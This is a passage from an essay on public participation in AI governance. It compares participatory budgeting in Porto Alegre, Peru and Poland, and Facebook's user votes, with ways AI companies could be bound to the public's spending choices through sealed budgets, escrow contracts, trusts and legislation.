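Here P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with statement s. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B, and 98 percent of A and 60 percent of B agree with a statement. About 85 percent of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59. The statement would have failed, because the cut-off was about 0.72. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

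*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the method promising but warns that it lets the majority's principles govern everyone. The score partly protects against this, because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. It gives much less protection to a minority too small to form its own group, such as people with a particular disability.

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, and it more often described what a model should do than what it shouldn't. The trained models then performed as follows:

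| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3 percent | 72.4 percent |
| School mathematics | 85.6 percent | 85.2 percent |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine kinds | Higher on all nine kinds |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons. That lead was barely statistically significant, and the difference in helpfulness wasn't significant. The public's principles therefore made the model less biased with little or no loss of ability. Bias fell most on disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility.

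The models also answered some questions differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists are sure it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model refused more often to give political opinions, probably because its principles included impartiality. Although Americans had helped write its rules, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning than the other model's.

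This is good evidence that public input can change a model, but it doesn't show that the model did what the public asked. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow specific principles. Participants also never decided what should happen when two principles conflict, so that was left to the model.

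When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public constitution research, on respect for disability rights. It did not report adopting any others. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's staff would have added that principle anyway, so the research gave the models at most one principle they would otherwise have lacked.

### How a company could take back what the public gives

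A company can measure the public's influence on a model by training a second model without public input, but it can't rerun a year without a public vote to see how its spending would have differed. This makes it easy for a company to give the public money to spend on a cause while cutting its own spending on that cause, which economists call substitution.

Suppose an AI developer plans to spend $40 million on safety research next year, including $5 million on how chatbots treat teenagers. It then lets the public allocate another $10 million, and people give it all to the teenagers. The company could respond in at least three ways:

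| Millions of dollars | Original plan | Keeps its plan | Withdraws its 5 | Also cuts 5 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own spending on teenagers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Public's money for teenagers | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total for teenagers | 5 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Other safety research | 35 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| All safety research | 40 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

If the company withdraws its $5 million, the public has directed $10 million to the topic but the topic has gained only $5 million. More generally, let P be what the company planned to spend on a topic, V what the public gave it and C what the company still spends from its own funds. The topic's additionality is

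V + C − P,

which here is 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. If the company also cuts $5 million from other safety research, it spends no more on safety than it had planned, and the public's money has merely paid for work that the company would otherwise have funded. In every case the company could truthfully announce that the public had directed $10 million to protecting teenagers.

Withdrawing money isn't always dishonest. If the winning project is the same study the company was going to run, paying for it twice would be a waste. The company could move its $5 million to research on deception, and safety research would still gain the full $10 million. But voters might have chosen deception themselves if they had known that the study on teenagers already had $5 million. Sacramento's delegates had the same difficulty when they didn't know what the city would pay for anyway.

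Under this formula, a topic can also gain more than the public allocates to it. If a vote embarrassed the company into raising its own spending on teenagers from $5 million to $12 million, the topic would gain that extra $7 million plus the public's $10 million, or $17 million in total. This may have happened with school toilets in New York.

### A sealed record of planned spending

Someone can measure substitution only if they know P, and after the vote the company has every reason to remember a low figure. The remedy is to make it write the figure down beforehand:

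1. Before inviting proposals, the company lists what it plans to spend from its own resources on each safety topic in the coming year. It lists cash, staff time and computing power separately.
2. It gives the list to an outside auditor and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file.
3. The public proposes projects and votes, and the company spends the money.
4. At the end of the year, the auditor opens the list, checks it against the accounts and publishes the planned and actual figures for each topic.

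In the example, the auditor would report that the company had planned to spend $5 million on teenagers and had spent nothing of its own, so anyone could see the $5 million difference. Listing staff and chips separately matters because a company could keep its cash spending the same but move its best researchers to another topic.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash, so the company can't quietly replace the list later. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but someone could guess a short table of round numbers by trying millions of combinations. The company should therefore add a long string of random characters to the file before calculating the hash. The auditor also needs a copy of the file from the start, because the company could later refuse to disclose it.

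Sealing the list keeps competitors from reading the company's plans during the year. But voters need some idea of what the company will fund regardless of the vote, so it could publish a range for each topic, such as $3 million to $7 million, and seal the exact figures.

The company should write its list before seeing the ballot. Otherwise, it could put down zero for whatever looked popular, and all $10 million would seem additional. Even an early list could contain false figures, so the auditor should compare it with the previous year's spending, the hiring plans and the board-approved budget. A company is unlikely to falsify all of these to win an argument about one research topic.

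Companies also change their plans for reasons unrelated to the vote. If revenue falls and the company cuts every other safety topic by 20 percent, it would probably have cut the $5 million for teenagers to $4 million even without the vote. If it then spends none of its own money on them, it has withdrawn $4 million because of the vote, and the topic has gained $6 million instead of $5 million. Shybalkina and Bifulco used the same reasoning when they compared New York districts that had joined with those that hadn't. Here, the topics that didn't win serve as the comparison.

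Substitution becomes harder to detect in the second year. Once the company has learned that the public will reliably pay for research on teenagers, it can honestly plan to spend nothing on it. The sealed list would then show zero, and the auditor would find no substitution. To prevent this, the auditor could keep using the topic's share of the budget from before the first vote. Research on teenagers received $5 million of $40 million, or 12.5 percent, so if the company's own safety budget grew to $80 million, the auditor would expect it to spend $10 million on that research. The 12.5 percent share would become less meaningful as the risks changed, and after several years someone would have to set a new one.

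The auditor would also have to fix a detailed list of topics before the vote. New York's gain for public housing nearly disappeared when researchers combined it with another kind of housing. A single total for "safety" would similarly hide shifts between safety topics.

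## How participation is captured or becomes symbolic

Taking back the money is one way to undo a participatory budget. Another is capture, in which a sponsor or an organised group controls the process for its own ends. Participation can also become symbolic, when people still meet and vote but don't affect the decisions. Capture and symbolic participation usually develop slowly enough for outsiders to notice early if they look at the right figures.

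### Porto Alegre's slow decline

Porto Alegre's mayor suspended the participatory budget in 2017, but it had been shrinking for about twenty years. According to a World Resources Institute case study by Abers and colleagues, it controlled about 15 percent of the whole city budget from 1991 to 1994 and mostly 8 or 9 percent from 1995 to 2000. The share slipped a little after 2005 and fell sharply after 2009.

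The early fall doesn't look deliberate, because participants allocated roughly what was left after the city had paid its staff and running costs, and changes in federal law after 1995 cut the city's income. The later fall is harder to excuse, because the city's total capital spending was rising. In 2013 the city budgeted for a federal loan of 403 million reais for World Cup works, more than twice the value of all the projects in that year's Investment Plan.

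Porto Alegre also stopped building much of what residents chose. The figures on value come from Lefebvre's *Changing Urban Movements Repertoires Following the Erosion of Porto Alegre's Participatory Budgeting* (2024). Lefebvre spent five months in the city interviewing community leaders and watching meetings.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the Investment Plans | 5,556 (1994–2004) | 3,712 (2005–16) |
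| Share completed by about the end of the period | 82 percent | 42 percent |
| Value of completed projects | 524 million reais (2001–04) | 18 million reais (2013–16) |

Attendance did not reveal this problem. Abers and colleagues found that it stayed fairly stable after 2009, and surveys up to that year show that most participants were still poorer and less educated than the population as a whole. The completion rate for each year's projects and the participatory budget's share of capital spending would have revealed the problem much sooner.

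The city made both figures hard to get. Under the Workers' Party, it had begun letting people track projects online, but later governments let the data disappear, and Lefebvre reports that the city has released no reliable figures since 2017. When a sponsor stops publishing a figure, outsiders should probably assume that it got worse.

Residents also lost control over the choices. The mayor's office handed the process to three agencies that coordinated badly, and the city removed term limits for members of the budget council. A former president of a residents' association told Lefebvre that his community had won approval for new housing, but that the project never appeared in the published plan because someone friendlier with the administration had intervened. By 2023 officials were regularly refusing residents' proposals on technical grounds that Lefebvre considers unrealistic. They instead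 offered a *cardápio*, a menu of works that the city had written and presented as easier to obtain.

Success may explain part of the decline. Several activists said people lost interest once their neighbourhoods had water and sewers. But success can't explain why the city left so many approved projects unbuilt.

The process has since returned on a small scale. In its 2025 budget bill, the Prefeitura de Porto Alegre, the city government, reserves 20 million reais for residents' demands and says this is double the amount reserved three years earlier. The total budget was 12.36 billion reais, according to the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, the city legislature. The reserve is about 0.16 percent of that, roughly a hundredth of the share that residents controlled in the early 1990s.

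### Compliance on paper in Peru

A 2003 law requires every local and regional government in Peru to use participatory budgeting, so a mayor can't suspend it. The finance ministry sets detailed rules for the process, which now takes place in more than 1,900 cities and towns a year.

Rosas-Morales, Poncelet and Antoine-Moussiaux (2025), in *Between bureaucracy and local politics*, draw on ten years of fieldwork in Ocongate, a rural district in the Andes. They found that municipal authorities used participatory budgeting mainly to show the central government that they followed its budgeting rules, so that it would keep funding them. No regulation required a municipality to adopt the priorities that residents' representatives chose, so officials could hold every required workshop and then discard the results.

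Oficina (2019) described participatory budgeting in Peru as "very formulaic", with officials calling the meetings and making most decisions with very little participation. Americas Quarterly reported that many municipalities outside Lima lacked the capacity to carry out approved projects, and that analysts were already warning of "participation fatigue".

McNulty and Abbott (2026) make the best case for the Peruvian law in *The Quiet Power of Participatory Democracy*. They expected to find few benefits and say they were wrong. In their national survey, 8 percent of adults had attended a participatory budgeting meeting. Places that put more money into the process spent more on things that benefit the poor, and places that kept it going for a long time had higher incomes and better education and health. One woman they met had started checking whether approved projects received their funding,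 and reported attempts at corruption to oversight boards.

Some of the causation may run the other way, since McNulty and Abbott also found that places with stronger community groups put more money into the process, and such places might have done better anyway. Men, particularly municipal officials, dominated the meetings McNulty observed around Lima in 2017. McNulty and Abbott conclude that bringing officials and residents together every year does some good even when the meetings are poor, and that a legal requirement keeps this going under mayors who don't care about it. That seems right, and Porto Alegre had no such requirement. But the benefit comes from officials learning about their towns and residents learning to watch their officials, which gives residents much less influence than deciding the budget would.

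The finance ministry could easily check that a workshop had taken place, but it would have learned more by collecting each municipality's draft investment plan before the workshops and comparing it with the final plan. If the two were nearly identical in most towns year after year, residents were probably changing very little. An AI developer required to consult the public every year could also meet the requirement without changing its plans, and comparing its plans from before and after each consultation would reveal this.

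### Schools and the vote in Poland

Polish cities often run the vote fairly and carry out the result, but some participants have a large advantage. Kowalska told Democracy Technologies, a website about participation, that the winning projects are often those with the best campaigns on the ground. City-run schools are extremely good at mobilising parents and neighbours, so they can dominate the vote and leave less chance for smaller projects with no institution behind them.

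Low turnout makes it easier for an organized group to capture a participatory budget. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that turnout was generally low, although it praised the cooperation between residents and city governments (Public Finance Focus, *Watchdog highlights success of participatory budgets in Poland*, 2019). Suppose 5,000 people in a district each vote for one of 30 projects, and a school persuades 600 parents to vote for its new sports field. The other 29 projects average about 152 votes each, so the school wins easily. If 15,000 people voted, the other projects would average nearly 500 votes, and a popular one could beat the school.

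It's debatable whether this counts as capture. The parents are residents, they want the sports field, and nobody cheated. Kowalska herself likes that campaigns bring neighbours together. Her stronger complaint is that the participatory budget sometimes pays for things the city should fund anyway. In that case the school's win also saves the city money, so it has little reason to change the rules.

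Kowalska's account is an informed impression rather than a count of winning projects. A city could check it after the first vote by publishing how much of the money went to schools and other public institutions, and how many of each winner's supporters voted for nothing else. If most of a school's supporters voted only for its project, the school probably got them to vote. The Method of Equal Shares would stop such a group from taking more than its share of the money, and a rule against funding the city's existing duties would address her complaint directly.

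At an AI developer, the equivalent of the school might be a university laboratory, a campaign group with a long mailing list or the company's own staff. A group that represents people harmed by chatbots may have no office, no mailing list and no one to write its proposal.

### Copying the meetings without the reforms

Porto Alegre's process lost power, but many of its imitators never had much because, as Baiocchi and Ganuza argue, they copied the meetings without the reforms that made the city act on what participants decided.

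More recent evidence supports them. The think tank study *Participatory budgeting in Europe* (FEPS, 2026) finds that the European versions are generally used to choose projects for discretionary spending, whereas the Brazilian original aimed to rebuild democracy and correct historic inequalities. Wampler and colleagues add that rules favouring the poor often disappeared as the idea spread, and that officials oversell programmes that have little funding. The Brazilian city of Blumenau, for example, put so little money into its process that residents could choose only minor improvements to existing schools and clinics, while Belo Horizonte and Porto Alegre were allocating tens of millions of dollars a year. Small discretionary sums also suit politicians who want to spread favours around, which Calabrese and colleagues suspected was happening in New York.

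This failure is easy to miss because nothing gets worse. A city can finish every project and attract more voters each year without letting them influence any of its important decisions. Completion rates would have shown the problem in Porto Alegre, but here they would be high.

Outsiders can detect symbolic participation before the first meeting by checking what the sponsor has changed about itself. Porto Alegre reorganised its administration to carry out the results of its participatory budget. If an AI developer launched a public budget and added only a website and a small team to run it, outsiders could predict fairly confidently that the rest of the company would carry on as before.

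### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published the best-known test for symbolic participation in 1969. Her "ladder of citizen participation" has eight rungs:

| Rungs, from the top | Arnstein's name for the group | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Citizen power | Decide, or bargain with officials who can't simply overrule them |
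| Placation, consultation, informing | Tokenism | Hear and be heard, while officials keep the decision |
| Therapy, manipulation | Non-participation | Attend while officials try to educate or "cure" them |

Arnstein's ladder is valuable chiefly because it judges participation only by who can decide, regardless of how many people came or how much they enjoyed it. By this test, Porto Alegre's budget council in the 1990s had something between partnership and delegated power. Peru's workshops are consultation wherever officials can discard the results, and letting residents choose from a menu the city wrote is probably close to placation.

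But Arnstein's ladder doesn't measure the scope of a decision. Residents with complete control over a new playground would rank higher than an advisory panel that persuaded the city to rewrite its whole housing budget. The ladder also doesn't measure whether anyone carries out the decision. Porto Alegre's residents kept most of their formal powers after 2005, so the process might have stayed on about the same rung while the completion rate halved. And because Arnstein contrasts the powerful with the powerless, the ladder doesn't cover cases such as a Polish school beating other residents in a fair vote.

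*Participatory AI* (Davies, Colom and colleagues, 2025) recommends a newer scale for AI called Democracy Levels, which Aviv Ovadya and others developed. At the low levels, the public only informs a decision that a company makes alone. Higher up, the result is binding. At the top, the public also governs the process, which Davies and colleagues say nobody has yet achieved on a large scale. They place the early company-led exercises at the low levels. The scale would help track whether a developer gives up more power over time, but anyone using it should also record the size of the pot and the completion rate.

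### Facebook's user votes

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook (now Meta) let users vote on changes to its terms of service and data use policies. This is the closest a large technology company has come to holding a binding public vote. The result would bind the company if more than 30 percent of active registered users voted, and would otherwise be advisory.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
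|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 200 million | More than 900 million | More than 1 billion |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | About 60 million | About 270 million | About 300 million |
| Votes cast | About 640,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.32 percent | 0.04 percent | 0.07 percent |
| Result | About 75 percent for the new rules | 87 percent for the old rules | 88 percent for the old rules |
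| What Facebook did | Accepted the result | Adopted the new rules | Adopted the new rules |

Turnout in the three votes never came close to the threshold, but Facebook applied the threshold inconsistently. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that when users supported the change in 2009, the company said it would ignore the threshold and consider the vote valid. In June 2012, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, 297,883 people voted to keep the old rules. This time Facebook applied the threshold and adopted the new rules.

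Facebook had known for three years that its turnout threshold was a problem. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported in 2009 that the company would lower it. The threshold was still 30 percent in June 2012, when Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, announced the second vote. Schrage acknowledged in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the process hadn't changed since 2009. Because the threshold was a percentage of users, the number of votes needed had more than quadrupled as the site grew.

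In Facebook's last user vote on its rules, one proposed change was to remove the clause that gave users a vote. Most of the other changes were arcane, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012). The polls stayed open for seven days. An outside auditor confirmed that 589,141 people voted to keep the existing documents, and Schrage (2012) announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* that Facebook would adopt the new ones anyway. Users haven't had a binding vote on the rules since.

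Facebook had a reasonable defence. It had published the threshold in advance and told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds. Fewer than one user in a thousand voted in December, and those who did were self-selected, so they could hardly represent a billion people. Schrage also said that users' comments had led to clarifications in the text, and that regulators now held the company to account in ways they hadn't in 2009. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, required regular audits of its privacy practices.

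This defence is weak because almost no vote of this kind could have met the threshold. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that 30 percent turnout in one week was a difficult standard, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*. Even Rio Grande do Sul's heavily advertised vote got about 15 percent. After the first vote, anyone could have calculated that turnout would have to rise almost a hundredfold to reach the threshold.

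If Facebook's real worry was that the voters were unrepresentative, it could have put the same question to 2,000 randomly chosen users and promised to follow the answer. Apart from any bias in who replied, the result would have been within two or three percentage points of what users as a whole wanted. A turnout threshold protects a company from an unrepresentative minority, but if turnout never reaches the threshold, the company can keep its promise to be bound by votes without ever acting on one.

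### Are AI companies' exercises public relations?

Researchers called the 2009 Facebook vote "democracy theatre", meant to "ward off future criticism." Critics now make much the same charge against AI companies, accusing them of participation-washing, which means involving the public to look accountable while keeping control of every decision. Davies and colleagues think doing participation badly is worse than not doing it.

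Critics often target OpenAI's 2023 programme Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI models should behave. The teams tried methods such as deliberative polling and having communities probe models for faults. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, objects that the work was purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releases. It says the programme resembled "market research masquerading as a public good." It also objects that OpenAI asked how AI could improve democracy, not how to make its own AI development democratic, and that the programme therefore gave nobody a way to question whether OpenAI should build a system at all.

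The institute is right that OpenAI's 2023 grants gave the public no power. The comparison with market research is also fair to the extent that a company can ask the same people the same questions in public participation and in market research. The two differ in what the company must do with an answer it dislikes, and OpenAI was not required to act on any of the answers.

When OpenAI announced the grants, it said the experiments weren't meant to bind its decisions, at least for the time being, and that it hoped they would produce tools for informing later ones. It was sensible to develop the methods before making the results binding. In 2023 nobody had a tested way to consult the world about a chatbot, and a binding open online vote could have been decided by whoever made the most fake accounts. Porto Alegre's government also spent its first year looking for a method.

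A company's first-year exercise would be advisory whether the company was honestly testing a method or doing public relations, so the early experiments can't settle which it is. A company that is honestly testing a method should be able to say in advance what result would persuade it to hand over a decision, which decision that would be and roughly when. Its later rounds should then carry more authority than earlier ones. If the exercises are public relations, each new round will involve more people or better software, but the company will still decide everything.

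A company's response to unwelcome results is even better evidence of public influence. Outsiders could count how often the public asked for something the company had opposed, and how often the company then did it to its own disadvantage. A change that staff already wanted shouldn't count. It would also help to know which department runs the exercise and whether its head can change a product or a research budget. At Facebook, the executive who announced the last two votes ran communications and marketing.

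A company can also overstate public support by reporting results selectively. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a workshop in which Montreal residents compared images from a model trained on local people's preferences with images from an ordinary one. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the locally trained model, 300 favoured the ordinary one and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani reports all three numbers and treats the neutral answers as important. A company could truthfully have announced that 70 percent of the judgements expressing a preference favoured its new model, without mentioning that more than half of all judgements were neutral.

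The record so far fits the critics' reading somewhat better. More than three years after OpenAI announced the grants, it has not made any decision by the public binding, and its reviewers had the final say in its 2025 exercise as well. That doesn't show bad faith, since the staff who run these experiments may want the public to have more authority but lack the power to give it. But each round that leads only to another experiment weakens the argument that experiments must come first.

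### Depending on the developer

People helping to set an AI developer's budget may depend on the company for most of what they know about the options, whereas residents of Porto Alegre could see for themselves that their street was unpaved. If staff write the briefing, they can make a danger seem unlikely just by leaving out a test result, and participants would have no way to notice.

The company may also supply the AI tools that participants use to weigh the proposals. Many would ask a chatbot to explain them, and some might let an AI agent argue on their behalf. The Odyssean Institute warns that using AI to scale up deliberation could make people rely on it too much and expose the process to private control. Even a slight, unintended bias could decide a close vote. Suppose 60 percent of voters ask the company's chatbot for help, and its wording moves one in twenty of them from an outside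 audit to a project the company prefers. That shifts 3 percent of all votes and changes the gap between the two projects by 6 percentage points. Organisers could test for this beforehand by asking several companies' models to explain the same ballot and comparing the answers, and they should give voters a summary written by people outside the company.

Money creates a less obvious kind of dependence. Panel members who find the fee useful may hesitate to annoy the company that chooses the next panel. Nonprofits have more at stake. The Pittsburgh orchestra that received a tenth of its annual budget from the OpenAI Foundation has no particular reason to criticise OpenAI, but a digital rights group or a local newsroom might, and a developer would want organisations like these to recruit voters and check results. An independent body could pay participants from money the company provides in advance.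 Organisations that help run the process should disclose how much of their income comes from the developer, and those that depend heavily on it shouldn't judge whether the company kept its promises.

Participation can quiet community groups even when nobody intends it to, as in Porto Alegre. As these groups began to run childcare centres and other services with city money, they started competing with one another for funds. In the Partenon district, about 20 residents' associations had formed an independent council before the participatory budget existed. One of its founders told Lefebvre that the council gradually came to spend all its time on the budget meetings, which he considers a mistake. Across the city, protests, occupations and petitions aimed at the government fell from more than 30 a year in the late 1980s to about 10 a year in the late 1990s.

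That was a good bargain while the city was building what people asked for. When the city stopped, most of Partenon's leaders sought personal contacts among politicians or jobs inside the administration instead of returning to protest. The groups that might have forced the city to restore the process had lost the habit of acting together. Organisations that join an AI developer's public budget would be wise to keep some meetings, staff and income independent of the company.

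## What could bind a company to the result

A mayor who ignores a participatory budget can lose the next election, and residents can use the published budget to show what the city failed to build. Some countries also require the process by law, and neighbourhood groups can protest when the city breaks its promises. None of these pressures is enough alone. Porto Alegre had no law to protect its process, and Peru has one that officials can satisfy just by going through the formalities.

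An AI company faces hardly any of these pressures over its research budget, so it would need a substitute for each:

| What makes a mayor comply | Nearest equivalent at a company |
|---|---|
| Elections | Someone outside management who can replace directors or block their decisions |
| A published budget | Outsiders who can see the accounts and publish what they find |
| Law | A contract, a company charter or a statute |
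| Organised residents | Employees, customers and campaign groups that stay active between votes |

Employees have already shown that they can organise. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, report that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* warns against relying on them to act in the public interest when they have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's stock market listing left hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each, according to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.

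Campaign groups have less inside knowledge but fewer conflicts of interest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on temporary assemblies and too little on lasting publics. That is a good reason to involve lasting organisations in a company's budget, because someone must be there to complain if the money hasn't arrived a year later.

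### How much authority the company gives up

The Democracy Levels, the scale that Davies and colleagues recommend, run from 0 to 5. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, based them partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes in stages from the driver to the software. For a $20 million pot for safety research, the levels would look like this:

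| Level | What the public does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; staff allocate the money |
| 1 | Advises when the company asks, on a question the company has chosen |
| 2 | Chooses a complete list of projects, which the company funds unless it uses a veto procedure that it set out beforehand |
| 3 | Chooses a list that the company must fund, unless a project proves illegal or impossible |
| 4 | Does the same whenever a condition agreed in advance is met, such as the start of a new year |
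| 5 | Also decides when votes happen and what rules they follow |

A yearly participatory budget with a binding result would be at Level 4. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Community Forums at Level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of appointed experts, is at Level 4 when it rules on individual posts but only Level 1 when it advises on policy, where the decisions are larger.

A higher level isn't always better, because a binding result commits the company to a poor decision if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. A cautious company could make its results binding for two years and then review the process.

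The framework also asks whether an organisation has the technical and legal means to bind itself. A company can announce a Level 3 process that nobody could hold it to, and users had no way to save Facebook's votes when the company abolished them. The available instruments differ a good deal in this respect. The levels in the last column are rough estimates:

| Instrument | Who could enforce it | How the company could escape | Highest level it could secure |
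|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Usually nobody, unless it misled customers | Reinterpret or drop it | 1 |
| Contract with money in escrow | The independent body that signed it | Let it expire | 3, or 4 for the length of the contract |
| Trust, special share or board seat | Trustees or directors | Persuade shareholders to change the rules | 4 |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Those of Delaware and California, for OpenAI | Negotiate new terms with them or their successors | Whatever the company agreed to |
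| Condition on public money | The agency that pays | Turn down the money | 4, while the money lasts |
| Legislation | A regulator and the courts | Lobby for repeal or weak enforcement | 5 |

### Promises and contracts

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company's systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise within hours. By mid-October Anthropic had admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought it fell far short of Altman's promise.

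Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says OpenAI appears to be walking back Altman's pledge, which the company's announcement didn't mention.

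OpenAI may yet do what Altman promised, but nobody outside the company has a right to make it do so. A promise to act on the result of a public vote would have the same weakness. Precise wording would help, because "we will pay $20 million to the winning projects by 1 March" is much harder to reinterpret than "employee-like access".

A contract would let someone sue if the company ignored the result. Voters wouldn't be parties to it, so the company would have to sign with an independent body that had the right to enforce the result on their behalf. The company would also put the money in escrow before the vote, where a third party would hold it and release it only on agreed terms. After the vote, the third party would pay the winners even if the company disapproved of them.

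Escrow works less well for computing power and staff time, because the company has to supply these itself. It could instead leave a deposit. Suppose it promises a million chip-hours, which would cost $3 million elsewhere, and deposits $4 million. It gets back $4 for every chip-hour it supplies. If it stops after 600,000, it recovers $2.4 million, leaving the independent body $1.6 million. The body can buy the other 400,000 chip-hours for $1.2 million and use the remaining $400,000 to cover the cost of the delay. But if the company withholds access to an unreleased model, the body can't buy that access from another supplier. The contract would have to let the body ask a court to order access, which courts are more reluctant to do than to award money.

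The company can escape a contract by waiting for it to end. To slow its exit, it could keep two years of funding in escrow and top it up each year. If it disliked one year's result and stopped paying, the public would still have two more rounds in which to object.

### Trusts, board seats and attorneys general

A change in who controls the company could last longer than a contract. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects part of its board and is meant to keep the company to its public mission. The Collective Intelligence Project calls the trust a promising early step that is still unproven, particularly under pressure from shareholders. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

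The trustees also decide for themselves what benefits humanity. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that when companies design their governance to serve the public interest, the public must be able to contest the companies' decisions. A trust could allow this by taking on a narrow duty that outsiders can check, such as voting against any director who had failed to fund the public's chosen projects.

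*Shared Code* suggests other ways to give outsiders power. A council of experts and members of the public could hold a board seat. That one director could easily lose a vote, but would see the budget before the company approved it and could object to cuts in research that the public had chosen to fund. An outside organisation could hold a golden share, with the right to block particular violations of the company's mission. If failing to pay for winning projects counted as a violation, the holder could block other spending until the company paid. A public wealth fund with enough shares could help elect the board.

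Shareholders can undo many such arrangements unless they were firmly built in from the start. The online marketplace Etsy gave in to investor pressure and gave up on becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good. A company is most likely to accept a strong trust or golden share when it is young, before powerful shareholders have something to lose.

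OpenAI is open to another kind of pressure because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. State attorneys general enforce charity law, and the foundation answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after the company accepted conditions. One condition requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues.

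Voters elect both attorneys general, so this oversight is the closest OpenAI comes to answering to an electorate. But the attorneys general enforce the charity's mission rather than the public's choice of projects, and members of the public generally can't sue to enforce it themselves. An attorney general would have more to enforce if a donor gave the Foundation money on the written condition that the public allocate it. Money that the board sets aside for a vote has much less protection, because the board can reverse its decision.

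### Public money and legislation

A government that buys AI services or subsidises data centres could require the company to run a participatory budget in return. If the company didn't comply, the government could withhold payment, which is quicker than suing. The government would have to check that the company had funded the projects and not just held the meetings, or it would repeat Peru's mistake. The condition would apply only to companies that want the money, and the next government could drop it.

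Legislation could cover every large developer, set the size of the pot, have an independent body run the vote, and let a regulator fine companies that didn't pay. The Harvard Law Review's *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* proposes bringing the public into regulation itself. It uses participatory budgeting as one model because residents share authority with officials, help to set the agenda and stay involved for months or years. Its American examples from AI fall well short of this. In one, a Level 1 case, a federal agency asked for comments on AI models in 2024, received 332, and based much of its report on them and on other outreach.

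The United States looks unlikely to pass a strong federal law at present. Kornbluh reports that President Trump said the country opposes "anything to control" AI. Individual states and other countries could still act, although a company might respond by moving its work elsewhere or withholding a product.

### Tracing what the public asked for

Whoever enforces the result needs to know whether the company carried it out. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger" that links what people contributed to what changed in an AI system. It would work roughly as follows:

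1. Someone reports that a tool for designing public spaces keeps leaving out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger gives the report a permanent identifier and records what the person consented to and how much they were paid.
2. Staff change the system and cite the report as the reason.
3. They write a test that anyone with access can repeat, such as a set of prompts and a guide for scoring the images.
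4. They run the test on every later version and record the result.
5. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher", which pauses that function until staff fix it.

A ledger would be useful for a participatory budget because paying for a study doesn't oblige a company to act on the findings. Suppose people vote for a study of whether a chatbot recognises indirect signs of suicidal intent. The company could fund the study, fix the problem and then let it return in the next model. With a ledger, the company would have to keep running the test that the public's money paid for.

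Good records of participation are rare even among projects that take it seriously. Mushkani examined the public documents of four AI projects in urban planning. Only one stated how it paid participants, and none fully documented which contributions led to which changes.

The ledger can show that staff cited a report when they made a change, but not that they would have acted differently without it. Like the sealed spending list, it uses digital fingerprints to reveal any later changes to the record. Mushkani says it isn't a legal instrument, and nobody has yet tested it in a long-running public service. A voucher also works only where an organisation has agreed to obey it. A city could let residents pause its own use of a chatbot, but not anyone else's. The city could, however, require the supplier to hand over the ledger with each new version as a condition of purchase.

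### Evaluators inside the companies

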